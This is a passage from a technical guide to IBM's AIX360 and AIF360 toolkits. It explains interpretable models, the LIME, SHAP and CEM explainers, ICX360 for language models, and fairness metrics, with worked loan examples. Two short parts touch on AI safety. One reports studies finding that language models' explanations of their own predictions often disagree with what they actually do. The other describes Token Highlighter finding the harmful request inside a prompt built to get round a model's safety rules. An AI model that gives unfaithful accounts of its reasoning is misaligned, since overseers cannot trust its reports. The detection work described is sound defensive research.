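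GLRM models can have dozens or even hundreds of rules, and Arya and colleagues concede that one with tens of rules may take real effort to read. AIX360 makes this easier by separating the rules with one condition from the rest. The contributions of a feature's single-condition rules add up to a step-shaped curve. If debt of at most 20% adds 0.3, at most 40% adds 0.5 and at most 60% adds 0.2, the curve is at 1.0 for debts up to 20%, 0.7 between 20% and 40%, 0.2 between 40% and 60%, and 0 above that. The toolkit draws one plot per feature, starting with the features whose contribution varies most across the data. It can print the rules with more than one condition separately.

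The plots may omit features that the model uses. If the model uses age only in combination with other features, for example in a rule about young people with short credit histories, age has no curve. Anyone checking for unfair treatment therefore has to read the longer rules as well.

### RIPPER, CoFrNets and Interpretable Model Differencing

RIPPER, which William Cohen published in 1995, is much older than the other methods. It learns one rule, sets aside the examples that the rule covers, and learns the next rule from the rest. Dash and colleagues still rated its accuracy as state of the art for rule sets in 2018, but methods of this type do not explicitly weigh accuracy against complexity. On a bank-marketing dataset, RIPPER and the solver version of BRCG were both about 90% accurate, but RIPPER used an average of 56 rules and conditions in total, compared with 10 for BRCG.

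CoFrNets are neural networks in the form of a continued fraction, a₀ + 1/(a₁ + 1/(a₂ + …)), where each a is a weighted sum of the input features. *CoFrNets* (Puri, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2025) describes three variants of the design, which PyPI dates to 2021. The simplest gives each feature its own fraction, so a user can plot the effect of each feature, as with GLRM. In the full variant, every fraction uses all the features. To interpret it, the user has to calculate how the output responds to each feature or expand the fractions into a long polynomial, so it is "directly interpretable" only in a loose sense. On seven real datasets of tables, text and images, Puri and colleagues found that CoFrNets matched or beat other interpretable models and ordinary neural networks.

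Interpretable Model Differencing (IMD), from 2023, describes where two models disagree. A bank could use it to compare its loan model before and after bias mitigation. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) presents another method for such comparisons, DeltaXplainer. This method pools the training data of both models, labels each record by whether the models agree on it, and trains a decision tree on those labels. The branches that end in disagreement serve as rules. For example, a rule might show that the models differ mainly on applicants under 25 with high debt.

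### ProfWeight: a simple model with a complex teacher

Some users already have an accurate neural network but want to work with something simpler. ProfWeight uses the network to decide which training examples the simple model should concentrate on. Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Simple Models with Confidence Profiles*, set out these steps:

1. Attach a small classifier, called a *probe*, to several layers of the trained network. Each probe predicts the label from that layer's output, and the network itself stays fixed.
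2. Train the simple model in the usual way and keep only the probes that are more accurate than it is.
3. For each training example, record how much confidence each of these probes has in the true label. The average is the example's weight.
4. Train the simple model again with these weights.

An easy example might get confidences of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 from three successive probes, giving it a weight of 0.9. A hard one that the network resolves only near the end might get 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, giving it a weight of 0.3. The easy example then counts three times as much in training the simple model. Dhurandhar and colleagues compare this to a teacher telling a student which parts of the syllabus to skip. A variant trains another small network to set the weights.

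If young borrowers are hard for a lender's network to classify, ProfWeight gives them less weight, and the simple model may work less well for them.

The taxonomy lists ProfWeight under surrogates, but ProfWeight trains its simple model on the true labels, not the network's predictions. The method may well improve the simple model, but it doesn't make that model agree with the network. An executive who wants to know what the bank's existing network does would be better off with BRCG rules trained on the network's outputs.

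The main evidence comes from a semiconductor plant, where engineers wanted to predict whether an etching process had removed too much metal, too little or the right amount. Dhurandhar and colleagues had 5,104 measurements for each of 100,023 wafers. They trained on the earliest 70% and tested on the latest 30%, which is closer to real use than a random split. The neural network was right 91.2% of the time, but the engineers preferred decision trees. An ordinary tree reached 74.3%, and ProfWeight raised this to 87.3%. *Distillation*, which trains a simple model to copy the complex one's probabilities, reached 75.6%.

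The researchers told an engineer which features mattered most in the improved tree: certain pressures, certain acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. According to Arya and colleagues' 2022 paper, the engineer began to control some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. The accuracy figures come from a sound test, but the rise in yield is harder to interpret because the developers, its only source, do not mention a comparison with similar wafers made under the old settings.

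ProfWeight helped less on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, where it improved four small networks by about 3 to 4 points. Using weights from the large network's final layer alone worked almost as well.

### TED: learning the reasons along with the decisions

TED (Teaching Explanations for Decisions) needs training data in which every decision comes with a reason. For example, a loan officer might have recorded the decision "refuse" and the reason "insufficient salary". TED merges the two into a single label, "refuse because of insufficient salary", and trains any ordinary classifier to predict it. For a new application, TED splits the predicted label back into a decision and a reason.

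The reasons are in language that people in the field already use, and the bank can list every reason the system will give. But TED predicts what an officer would have written and does not inspect how the classifier works, so there is no guarantee that the classifier used salary when it returned "insufficient salary".

Few datasets include the reasons for their labels, so the IBM team made one about staff retention. It has 10,000 fictional employees with eight features, such as position, salary competitiveness and time since joining. A program applied 25 rules to decide who was likely to leave, and the number of the matching rule served as the explanation. The rules cover situations such as a long wait for promotion, uncompetitive pay or a mid-career crisis.

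The early tests were similarly artificial. In 2018 Hind and colleagues used the two winning FICO rules to generate reasons, and changed the repayment labels wherever they conflicted with the rules. TED then gave the right reason 99.4% of the time, which the researchers suspected was artificially high. In *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (2019), Codella, Hind and colleagues tried more elaborate versions of TED on chemical odours and skin cancer, again with synthetic explanations.

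In the 2020 study, Hind and colleagues made the task harder by adding noise to imitate officers who disagree, raising the number of possible reasons above 30, and deleting most of the reasons from the training data. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, stayed near 100% accuracy with over 30 reasons. Two other algorithms became unstable, and their accuracy on reasons sometimes fell to 50%. With reasons for only 10% of the examples, accuracy dropped only slightly, because a first model could fill in the missing ones. This would save a bank much of the work of writing reasons. But rules again generated all the reasons, so the experiments show only that TED can recover consistent logic. They don't show how well it handles reasons written by real officers.

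TED also suits records of decisions better than records of outcomes. An officer can say why they refused a loan, but nobody can tell from an application why the borrower later defaulted. Hind and colleagues suggested in 2018 that asking for reasons might expose bias, because a biased decision is harder to justify. But an officer who refused someone for being young could easily write "insufficient job stability", and TED would learn to repeat that reason.

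### Readable from the start, or explained afterwards

If the bank's decisions come directly from two rules, the explanation cannot differ from the model. But a surrogate that agrees with a neural network on 90% of applicants gives a false account of the decision for the other 10%, and Bob cannot know whether he is one of them. Arya and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in a 2019 article that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead.

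The main objection to readable models is that they may make more mistakes, and each mistake harms someone. A clear reason for a rejection does little to help an applicant whom a better model would have approved. Arya and colleagues also point out that many banks have a working system they want to keep. These banks can only explain their system afterwards.

How much accuracy a readable model costs varies from one problem to another. Dash and colleagues compared BRCG, with the solver, to random forests on 15 datasets. The forest was more accurate on ten, but never by more than 3.6 percentage points, and the median gap was 0.4. Five of the datasets show the pattern:

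| Dataset | BRCG accuracy | Random forest accuracy | Rules plus conditions in BRCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 78.9% | 82.5% | 11 |
| Diabetes (Pima) | 74.1% | 76.1% | 5 |
| Bank marketing | 90.0% | 88.7% | 10 |
| Income (Adult) | 83.5% | 84.7% | 88 |
| Gas sensors | 98.0% | 99.7% | 124 |

The last column weakens the case for rules, because BRCG came close to the forest on the income and gas sensor data only with rule sets that few people would want to read. The comparison also favoured BRCG, since Dash and colleagues gave the forest the same binarised features instead of the exact numbers it can normally use.

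Wei and colleagues compared GLRM with boosted trees, a strong method that builds many trees in sequence. On the FICO data, the best GLRM version used dozens of rules and had an average squared error of 0.178 in its predicted probabilities, slightly better than the 0.180 of the boosted trees. For this kind of credit data, then, a long but readable model loses no accuracy, while cutting it down to two rules lowers accuracy by about two percentage points. The loss can be large on other data. In predicting bicycle rentals, GLRM accounted for 69% of the variation and boosted trees for 84%.

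These figures date from 2018 and 2019, so they may understate what the best current models would gain. They still suggest that a lender should train a readable model first, then measure on its own data how much a black box would gain. If the gain is only a point or two, the lender needs a good reason to accept decisions it can explain only approximately.

More recent work has made the choice less stark, partly by improving the surrogates. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) compares models trained on a forest's predictions with single trees that represent the forest, either picked from it or newly built. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a proof by Vidal and Schiffer that any random forest or set of boosted trees has an equivalent single decision tree, so a surrogate can even be exact. That tree may be far too large to read, though,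 and even checking whether a given tree matches the forest is *NP-hard*, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

The same survey describes *hybrid* models, which apply readable rules where these work well and pass the remaining cases to a black box. Training balances accuracy and complexity against *transparency*, the share of cases that the rules handle. A bank could decide most applications by rule and use a complex model only for the difficult ones. It would then have to check whose applications go to the complex model. If they came mostly from young people with short credit histories, that group would lose the benefit of readable decisions.

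## Explanations of a single prediction

Bob wants to know why the bank's model rejected his loan application. A real applicant from AI Explainability 360's credit tutorial can stand in for him. This person has an external risk estimate of 65, uses 57% of the limit on revolving credit and has had five credit inquiries in the last six months. The tutorial's model, a small neural network with 23 inputs and ten hidden units, was right 72% of the time on test data. Its raw scores for Bob convert to a 31% chance of repayment, so it classes him as a bad risk.

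The arithmetic for 23 features is too long to follow by hand, so the worked examples below use an invented model with three. This model also gives Bob 31%, and it approves anyone with at least 50%. The examples compare Bob with a *reference applicant* who has a risk estimate of 80, uses 20% of the limit and has no recent inquiries. The table shows the model's prediction for every combination of Bob's values and the reference applicant's.

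| Features with Bob's value (the rest have the reference value) | Chance of repayment |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| Risk estimate | 71% |
| Debt | 57% |
| Inquiries | 61% |
| Risk estimate and debt | 37% |
| Risk estimate and inquiries | 41% |
| Debt and inquiries | 51% |
| All three | 31% |

This model treats high debt and recent inquiries as two signs of the same problem. An applicant with just one of them loses at least 30 points, but adding the other takes away only 6 to 10 more.

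### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) relies on the idea that even a complicated model is roughly linear close to one applicant. It works in four steps:

1. Create many variations of Bob's application by changing some of his values.
2. Run the bank's model on each variation.
3. Give each variation a weight, which shrinks as the variation gets less like Bob.
4. Fit a linear model to the predictions, using only a few features. Its coefficients are the explanation.

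In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that makes this total as small as possible:

sum over variations z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for using many features

Here f is the bank's model and π(z) is the weight of a variation.

Suppose the weights shrink so quickly that only Bob's own application and the three variations with a single change count. Giving Bob the reference value for the risk estimate raises his chance by 20 points, for debt by 10, and for inquiries by 6. These gains are LIME's coefficients, so the risk estimate looks like the main reason for the refusal. But if all eight rows of the table count equally, the coefficients become 20, 22 and 18, and debt looks like the main reason.

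LIME's explanation can change even when Bob and the model stay the same. The user decides how quickly the weights shrink, and no choice is obviously correct. LIME also draws its variations at random, so two runs can give slightly different explanations.

### SHAP

SHAP uses the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players here are Bob's features, and the amount to divide is the gap between his prediction and the reference applicant's. The value of feature i is:

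φᵢ = sum over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in the set S, and v(S) is the prediction when the features in S have Bob's values and the rest have reference values. The formula amounts to adding Bob's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in the prediction when feature i's value is added.

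For debt there are four cases:

| Bob's values already present | Weight | Effect of adding his debt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 91% to 57% (−34) |
| Risk estimate | 1/6 | 71% to 37% (−34) |
| Inquiries | 1/6 | 61% to 51% (−10) |
| Risk estimate and inquiries | 1/3 | 41% to 31% (−10) |

The weighted average is −22. The same calculation gives −20 for the risk estimate and −18 for inquiries. The three add up to −60, exactly the gap between 91% and 31%. LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to the gap, and with the steep weights they came to only 36.

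The result depends on the reference applicant. If that applicant also used 57% of the limit, Bob's debt would get a value of zero, however much debt affected the model's predictions in general. With 23 features, there are about 8.4 million combinations to try. The version in AIX360's *Local Black Box Explainers* is SHAP's `KernelExplainer`, which estimates the values from a sample of combinations and takes its reference values from background data that the user supplies.

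### The Contrastive Explanations Method

The Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) explains a classification by identifying two kinds of feature sets, instead of giving features a score. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, borrowed these two concepts from medicine and criminology. A *pertinent positive* is a minimal set of features whose presence is enough for the classification, and a *pertinent negative* is a minimal set whose absence is necessary for it. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills probably has flu rather than pneumonia. The cough, cold and fever are the pertinent positives, and sputum and chills are the pertinent negatives.

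The clearest example is a handwritten 3. The pertinent positive is the part of the strokes needed for the network to classify the image as a 3. The pertinent negative is a short horizontal line missing from the top, because adding it would make the network classify the image as a 5.

To find a pertinent negative for Bob, CEM looks for the changes to his record that make this total as small as possible:

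c × f + β × (sum of absolute changes) + (sum of squared changes) + γ × (squared reconstruction error)

With two classes, the first part is:

f = the larger of (score for "bad" − score for "good") and −κ

The tutorial's network gives Bob raw scores of 0.41 for "bad" and −0.39 for "good", so f starts at 0.80. f falls below zero once the changes turn the decision into an approval. κ sets how clear the approval should be, and a clearer one brings no further benefit. The β term pushes most of the changes to exactly zero, so the explanation includes few features, and the squared term keeps the remaining changes small.

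The last part uses an autoencoder, the kind of network behind DIP-VAE. After training on real applications, it reconstructs realistic ones more accurately than strange ones. A changed record with 30 satisfactory credit agreements but only 19 in total would have a large reconstruction error, which steers CEM away from it.

The autoencoder is optional. Dhurandhar and colleagues left it out for a dataset of company invoices because any combination of values seemed reasonable, and for brain scans because they had too few scans to train one well. Loan features constrain one another, so a bank has more reason to include it.

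To find a pertinent positive, CEM selects the part of Bob's record to keep and blanks the rest. The total has the same form, but the two scores in f swap places because the decision must now stay the same.

### Pertinent negatives, counterfactuals and advice

A *counterfactual* is a version of Bob's application, usually changed as little as possible, that would get a different decision. A pertinent negative also changes the decision, but CEM can only add to the record to find one. Adding to a drawing means putting ink on a blank background, but for a loan application the user has to choose a value that means "nothing there", and zero is the obvious choice.

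With zero as the blank value, raising Bob's risk estimate from 65 to 80 counts as an addition. This change brings him to 51% in the invented model, so it is a valid pertinent negative. Paying off debt is a removal, so CEM can't suggest it. A counterfactual search could, and would find that cutting his debt to 20% of the limit brings him only to 41%, but that also having no recent inquiries brings him to 71%.

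Neither result is necessarily advice. Bob cannot directly raise his risk estimate, which resembles a credit score, by 15 points, but he can pay down debt and wait until the inquiries are more than six months old. Even then, the counterfactual assumes that the bank keeps the same model and that his other features stay the same. If he closes an old account after paying it off, for example, the average age of his accounts may fall.

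US lenders do not have to tell rejected applicants how to get approved. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a lender that refuses an application must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) treats explaining how features affected a decision and finding plausible paths to approval as separate policy issues. A bank could meet the legal duty by giving Bob a list of reasons from SHAP, and he might still not know what to do next.

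### Images, real applicants, curves and time series

Several other AIX360 methods also explain single predictions, but they suit different data or give the answer in a different form.

CEM-MAF, the version of CEM for complex images, explains classifications in terms of recognisable attributes. It does this because a colour photograph has no blank background like a drawing's, and a list of pixels would be hard to interpret. For a portrait, the explanation might be that the classification depends on the absence of glasses.

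The exemplar-based method, Nearest Neighbor Contrastive Explainer, compares Bob with real applicants. An autoencoder compresses each applicant's record into eight numbers by default, and the method returns the three nearest applicants with a different prediction. Users can also supply tags, such as high and low income, so that the method tends to compare applicants who share a tag. Every combination of values it returns has actually occurred, which CEM does not guarantee. But an approved applicant may differ from Bob in many ways, and he can't tell which of them mattered. ProtoDash would instead show his loan officer similar applicants whom the model also refused.

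Grouped Conditional Expectation tries 25 values for each feature by default, so plotting two features together takes 625 predictions and produces a surface. For Bob, the surface for debt and inquiries would show that improving just one of them barely helps, which no single score from LIME or SHAP reveals.

Three explainers handle time series. TSLIME fits a linear model to altered versions of a sequence. TSSaliency starts from a flat line at the average value, moves step by step towards the real sequence, and adds up how sensitive the model is to each point along the way. TSICE changes a stretch of the sequence and records how the forecast changes. According to the release notes reproduced by Safety CLI, varying one feature while holding the others fixed makes no sense for time series, because neighbouring readings depend on each other. TSICE therefore alters whole stretches while preserving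 their structure.

Arya and colleagues list Python 3.6 for SHAP, CEM and CEM-MAF, and Python 3.10 for LIME and the other methods in this section. So a bank that wants to use AIX360's versions of both LIME and SHAP for Bob needs two separate installations.

### Faithfulness and monotonicity

AIX360 has two metrics for the quality of an explanation. Both need an importance score for each feature, so they apply to LIME and SHAP but not directly to CEM.

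*Faithfulness* tests whether the features with the highest scores are the ones that matter most to the model. The software replaces one of Bob's values with a *base value*, which stands for a missing feature, and records the model's confidence in its original decision. It does this for each feature in turn. Blanking an important feature should reduce the confidence a lot, so the metric is:

faithfulness = −correlation(importance, confidence after blanking)

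A score of 1 is the best possible and −1 the worst. In the invented model, the initial confidence in refusing Bob is 69%. With the reference applicant's values as the base, the figures are:

| Feature | Importance from LIME with steep weights | Importance from SHAP | Confidence in refusal after blanking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate | 20 | 20 | 49% |
| Debt | 10 | 22 | 59% |
| Inquiries | 6 | 18 | 63% |

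LIME scores 1.00 and SHAP 0.28, even though the SHAP values are exactly what the Shapley formula requires. LIME has an advantage because, with steep weights, it changes one feature at a time, as the metric does. A low score can therefore mean that an explanation is wrong or that it measures importance differently from the metric.

*Monotonicity* starts with every feature at its base value and adds Bob's real values one at a time, in order of increasing importance. AIX360's *Metrics* defines the result as true if the model's performance rises with each addition. In LIME's order, the model's confidence in refusal rises from 9% to 39%, 49% and then 69%, so the explanation passes. But all of Bob's values count against him, so any order would pass, even the exact reverse, and the test can't be used to distinguish a good ranking from a bad one for applicants like him.

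An AIX360 notebook applies both metrics to LIME on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements. The model is a random forest with 97% accuracy. On the 30 test flowers, 83% of the explanations were monotonic. The mean faithfulness was 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.63, which AIX360 describes as fairly good. That is a wide spread on a scale from −1 to 1. Each score is a correlation over four features, so a single odd value can change it greatly.

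The choice of base value also matters. The notebook uses zero for every measurement, although no flower has petals of zero length. In loan data, zero is the best possible value for debt and inquiries but a very bad one for the risk estimate. Suppose the base value for Bob's risk estimate is 0 instead of 80, and replacing his estimate with it raises the confidence in refusal to 90%. If the other two base values stay the same, LIME's faithfulness falls from 1.00 to −0.92, although the explanation and the model haven't changed.

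Correlated features cause another problem. The tutorial's credit data has one column for inquiries in the last six months and another that leaves out the most recent week. Bob has five in both. Blanking only the first column creates an impossible applicant, with no inquiries in six months but five within part of that period. The model's prediction for this applicant reveals little about how it treats real ones. If the model relies on both columns, blanking either one may have so little effect that inquiries look unimportant. LIME and SHAP have the same weakness because they also mix values from different sources.

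*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) concludes that AIX360's two metrics do not adequately cover the properties an explanation can have. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications and sorted their metrics into 41 groups, but found no agreed standard. They list seven qualities to look for, of which AIX360's metrics test only fidelity to the model. The others include continuity and simplicity.

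Even for fidelity there are many different tests. The review's online version at DFKI, a German research centre for AI, groups AIX360's faithfulness metric with metrics that blank several features together or disturb all of them at random. Fidelity is hard to test because nobody has a correct explanation to compare with, which would require knowing how the model really reached its decision.

### How far explanations disagree

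Another way to judge explanations is to ask experts. The IT division of a large corporation used a language-processing model to sort customer complaints into a few hundred categories. The model was almost 95% accurate, but staff distrusted it because nobody could explain its mistakes. When the team tried CEM on misclassified complaints, the experts considered about 80% of its explanations reasonable, compared with 40% for the previous method, which resembled LIME. They also said CEM usually showed that the mistake was acceptable. The company built CEM into its software for managing cloud services.

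Arya and colleagues, who developed the toolkit, report this case but not how many complaints or experts were involved. The experts preferred CEM's explanations, which is useful for winning trust but doesn't show that CEM described the model more accurately. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that how plausible an explanation seems to people may not match how faithful it is to the model. If an explanation looks odd, a person cannot tell whether the explainer or the model is at fault.

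They also cite research in which different methods gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. This can happen without any mistake, as in Bob's case, where LIME with steep weights attributes the prediction to his risk estimate and SHAP attributes it to his debt.

Changing one setting of an explanation method can matter almost as much as changing the method. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) scored the parts of a text by how much they affected a language model's output. They measured the effect either by the model's probabilities or by comparing the wording of its outputs. On the same cases, the two kinds of ranking had an average correlation of only 0.43 to 0.58, where 1 would mean an identical order. Rankings from different ways of comparing wording agreed much better with each other, at 0.68 to 0.95.

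A bank could exploit such differences by trying several explainers and giving Bob whichever reason is most convenient. To avoid this, the bank should choose the method, its settings and the reference applicant before it looks at any individual refusal.

### ICX360: explaining text from language models

LIME and SHAP need a numerical output to explain, such as Bob's chance of repayment. If the bank uses a language model to summarise his file for a loan officer, the output is a paragraph. In November 2025 IBM researchers presented a separate toolkit, In-Context Explainability 360 (ICX360), which explains such a response by identifying the parts of the input that led to it. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes three methods.

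The first, MExGen, extends LIME and SHAP to generated text. It splits the input into sentences, phrases or words, deletes some of them and runs the language model again. A *scalarizer* then turns the result into a number. If the model's probabilities are available, this number is the average log probability of the words in the original output given the altered input. Otherwise, it is a measure of how similar the new output is to the original.

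Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate this with a short biography of Beyoncé and the question of where she was born. When the input includes the phrase "Born and raised in Houston", the model's output is that she was born and raised in Houston, which scores 1.0. Without the phrase, the output is that the answer is not in the context, which scores 0.01, so the phrase is important.

Each deletion means running a large model again, so MExGen reduces the number of runs in two ways. It scores large units first and examines only the most important ones in detail. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, the software scored every sentence and then scored single words only in the highest-scoring sentence. MExGen also limits the number of variations. Standard LIME creates thousands by default, while MExGen's version, C-LIME, can work with five or ten per unit and changes only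 a few units at once. Its version of SHAP, L-SHAP, changes a unit only together with its neighbours.

To test the explanations, the researchers deleted up to 20% of each input's text, starting with the parts ranked most important, and measured how much the output changed. A higher score means the explanation found parts that had a larger effect. The table compares C-LIME with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's method for text, and with rankings the language models produced when asked to explain their outputs. Scores are comparable only within a row.

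| Language model and task | C-LIME | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, answering questions | 56.4 | 38.5 (PartitionSHAP) |
| Llama-3-8B, summarising CNN and Daily Mail articles | 26.4 | 22.1 (PartitionSHAP) |
| Flan-UL2, summarising CNN and Daily Mail articles | 32.1 | 33.2 (PartitionSHAP) |
| Granite 3.3, one-sentence news summaries | 18.9 | 9.5 (self-explanation) |
| DeepSeek-V3, summarising CNN and Daily Mail articles | 14.1 | 13.5 (self-explanation) |

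MExGen beat PartitionSHAP on seven of the eight combinations of model and data, and it beat self-explanation every time. Its lead over DeepSeek-V3, the largest model in the test, was small. Deleting each unit once also came close to the more elaborate versions, scoring 54.9 in the first row. Like AIX360's faithfulness metric, the test favours methods that work by deleting parts of the input.

People's preferences did not always match the automated test results. Explanations based on probabilities had scored better in the tests, but of 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company, 64% preferred explanations based on similar wording and 31% preferred those based on probabilities. The practitioners also preferred C-LIME to L-SHAP, although their test scores were almost the same.

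Other studies give reasons not to rely on a language model's explanations of its own predictions. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked models to describe a change that would alter their answer, and found that the models' predictions often did not agree with this reasoning. Randl and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found the same problem, but addressed it by having the model propose several changes and testing whether each one altered the prediction. This was on average 16 times faster than SHAP.

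ICX360's second method, CELL, applies the contrastive idea to prompts. It searches for a small edit that changes the response in a way the user specifies, such as making it contradict the original. In one example, a model answered "Airline" when asked for the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles. CELL replaced "way" with "price", and the answer became "$1,099". Unlike CEM, CELL needs only the model's output.

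The third method, Token Highlighter, does need access to the model's internals. It measures how strongly each word of a prompt pushes the model towards a given reply, and its main use is to find the harmful part of a prompt written to get round a model's safety rules. In a prompt about training recruits in self-defence, it gave the highest score to the sentence with the request for ways to cause physical harm.

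None of the three methods explains the reasoning that many newer models write out before they answer. Wei and colleagues suggest treating this reasoning as extra input to the final response, so that a method like MExGen could score each step.

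## How AI Fairness 360 measures bias

AIF360 can measure bias in a dataset's labels before a model is trained, or in a model's predictions afterwards. *Group fairness* metrics compare the privileged group with the unprivileged group. *Individual fairness* metrics check whether similar people get similar outcomes. Most group metrics need only each person's group and label, plus the prediction when measuring a model, so a bank can apply them to a scoring model it rents and cannot inspect.

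Suppose a bank has records of 100 past borrowers, 60 in the privileged group and 40 in the unprivileged group. The favourable label is repayment. Forty people in the privileged group repaid, as did 10 in the unprivileged group.

### Metrics on the labels

The share of a group with the favourable label is its *base rate*. Here it is 40/60, or 66.7%, for the privileged group and 10/40, or 25%, for the unprivileged group. AIF360 compares the two rates by subtraction and by division:

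statistical parity difference = unprivileged rate − privileged rate = 0.250 − 0.667 = −0.417

disparate impact = unprivileged rate / privileged rate = 0.250 / 0.667 = 0.375

The toolkit keeps this order throughout. A difference of 0 or a ratio of 1 means that the groups are equal. For these two metrics, a lower value means that the unprivileged group gets the favourable label less often. Reweighing, one of AIF360's mitigation methods, can bring the difference to 0 by weighting the 100 people differently. Both numbers describe only the people in the records, who may not resemble the bank's future applicants.

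The difference and ratio versions of a metric can suggest different amounts of bias when rates are low. If a bank approves 2% of one group and 1% of the other, the difference is only −0.01, but the ratio is 0.5. Mahoney and colleagues write that the two versions convey essentially the same information, so users can pick whichever they find more comfortable, but that is not quite right in cases like this.

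### Metrics on the predictions

The bank now tests a classifier on the same 100 people and would approve everyone it expects to repay.

| | Privileged | Unprivileged |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model approves (true positive, TP) | 36 | 7 |
| Repaid, model refuses (false negative, FN) | 4 | 3 |
| Defaulted, model approves (false positive, FP) | 6 | 3 |
| Defaulted, model refuses (true negative, TN) | 14 | 27 |

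In AIF360 "positive" always means favourable, so a false positive is a loan for someone who will default. These counts give the rates that most of the group metrics compare:

| Rate | Formula | Privileged | Unprivileged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 0.700 | 0.250 | −0.450 |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.900 | 0.700 | −0.200 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.300 | 0.100 | −0.200 |
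| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.857 | 0.700 | −0.157 |
| False omission rate | FN / (FN + TN) | 0.222 | 0.100 | −0.122 |
| Error rate | (FP + FN) / everyone | 0.167 | 0.150 | −0.017 |

The difference in approval rates is the statistical parity difference for the predictions. Disparate impact is 0.250 / 0.700 = 0.357, compared with 0.375 for the labels, so the classifier has widened the gap slightly. AIF360 uses the same two metric names for labels and predictions, so a user who reports either metric should state whether it was calculated from labels or predictions.

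*Equal opportunity difference* is the difference in true positive rates, which here is −0.2. Of the people who repaid, the model would approve 90% in the privileged group but only 70% in the unprivileged group. *Average odds difference* averages the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate, and is also −0.2.

The error rate is slightly lower in the unprivileged group, so on that metric alone the classifier would appear to favour it. Three quarters of this group defaulted, and the model correctly refused most of them. Those correct refusals lower the group's error rate but don't help the three people the model wrongly refused.

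Whether a negative difference means that the unprivileged group is worse off depends on the metric. The unprivileged group's false negative rate is 0.3, compared with 0.1 in the privileged group, so here the positive difference of 0.2 means that the unprivileged group is worse off.

Average odds difference can also hide a problem, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. If the model approved 15 of the 30 unprivileged defaulters instead of 3, the gap in false positive rates would be +0.2 and the average would be 0. AIF360's documentation describes 0 as equality of odds, which is wrong in this case. The *average absolute odds difference*, which ignores the signs of the gaps, would be 0.2.

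Small groups make all these figures unstable. If the model approved one more of the ten unprivileged people who repaid, equal opportunity difference would halve to −0.1. Bellamy and colleagues split their datasets at random 25 times and found that the fairness metrics on census income data varied much more than accuracy did. The uncertainty was substantially greater on the German Credit dataset, which has 1,000 records.

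### What AIF360 calls explainers

AIF360 has a group of classes called *explainers*, which describe metrics but do not explain a model or the reasons for a gap between groups. According to AIF360's documentation, the text version briefly states what a metric is or how to calculate it, then gives its value. Another version adds the underlying counts and the ideal value in a format that other software can read.

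Even the text explainer's short descriptions need checking. In the German Credit data, with men as the privileged group, 499 of 690 men and 201 of 310 women have the favourable label. The explainer prints the difference between these rates as −0.075 and describes it as the privileged rate minus the unprivileged rate, but it is the reverse. A reader who trusted the description would conclude that women receive the favourable label more often than men.

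Bellamy and colleagues also outlined plans to trace a gap between groups to particular values of a feature. They illustrated this with police searches in Connecticut, where the search rate for black and Hispanic people, relative to that for white people, was higher in Hartford County than elsewhere. The first release contained only the basic reports.

### Individuals: consistency and the entropy index

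*Consistency* compares each person's outcome with those of the most similar people in the data:

consistency = 1 − average of |own outcome − mean outcome of the k nearest neighbours|

An outcome is 1 if favourable and 0 otherwise, and k is 5 by default. If the model refuses Bob but approves four of his five nearest neighbours, his gap is 0.8. A consistency of 1 means that everyone gets the same outcome as their neighbours. (AIF360's reference page seems to put the division by k in the wrong place.)

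Calculating consistency requires each person's features as well as their outcome, so the counts for the 100 borrowers are not enough. The score also depends on which people are treated as similar. If young applicants mostly resemble other young applicants because they all have short credit histories, a bank could refuse every one of them and still score close to 1.

The *generalized entropy index* treats each prediction as a benefit and measures how unequally the benefits are spread. Person i's benefit is bᵢ = prediction − label + 1. This makes it 2 for someone wrongly approved, 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for someone wrongly refused. With μ as the mean benefit, the index is:

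1 / (nα(α − 1)) × sum over people of [(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1]

The setting α controls how much weight different parts of the distribution get, and is 2 by default. When α is 1, the formula changes and the result is called the *Theil index*. Among the 100 borrowers, the benefit is 2 for nine, 1 for 84 and 0 for seven. The mean is 1.02 and the index with α at 2 is 0.077. An index of 0 would mean that everyone benefits equally.

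Mahoney and colleagues recommend this index to users who want a single number for both individual and group fairness. AIF360's *Getting Started* classifies it separately, as "distributional fairness", because the index does not account for how similar people are.

The between-group version replaces each person's benefit with their group's average, and comes to 0.0001 for the 100 borrowers. The value is so low because wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals offset each other within each group, fully in the unprivileged group (three of each) and nearly in the privileged group (six approvals and four refusals). A bank that relied on this number would miss a 20-point gap in the approval of good borrowers.

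### Searching for badly treated subgroups

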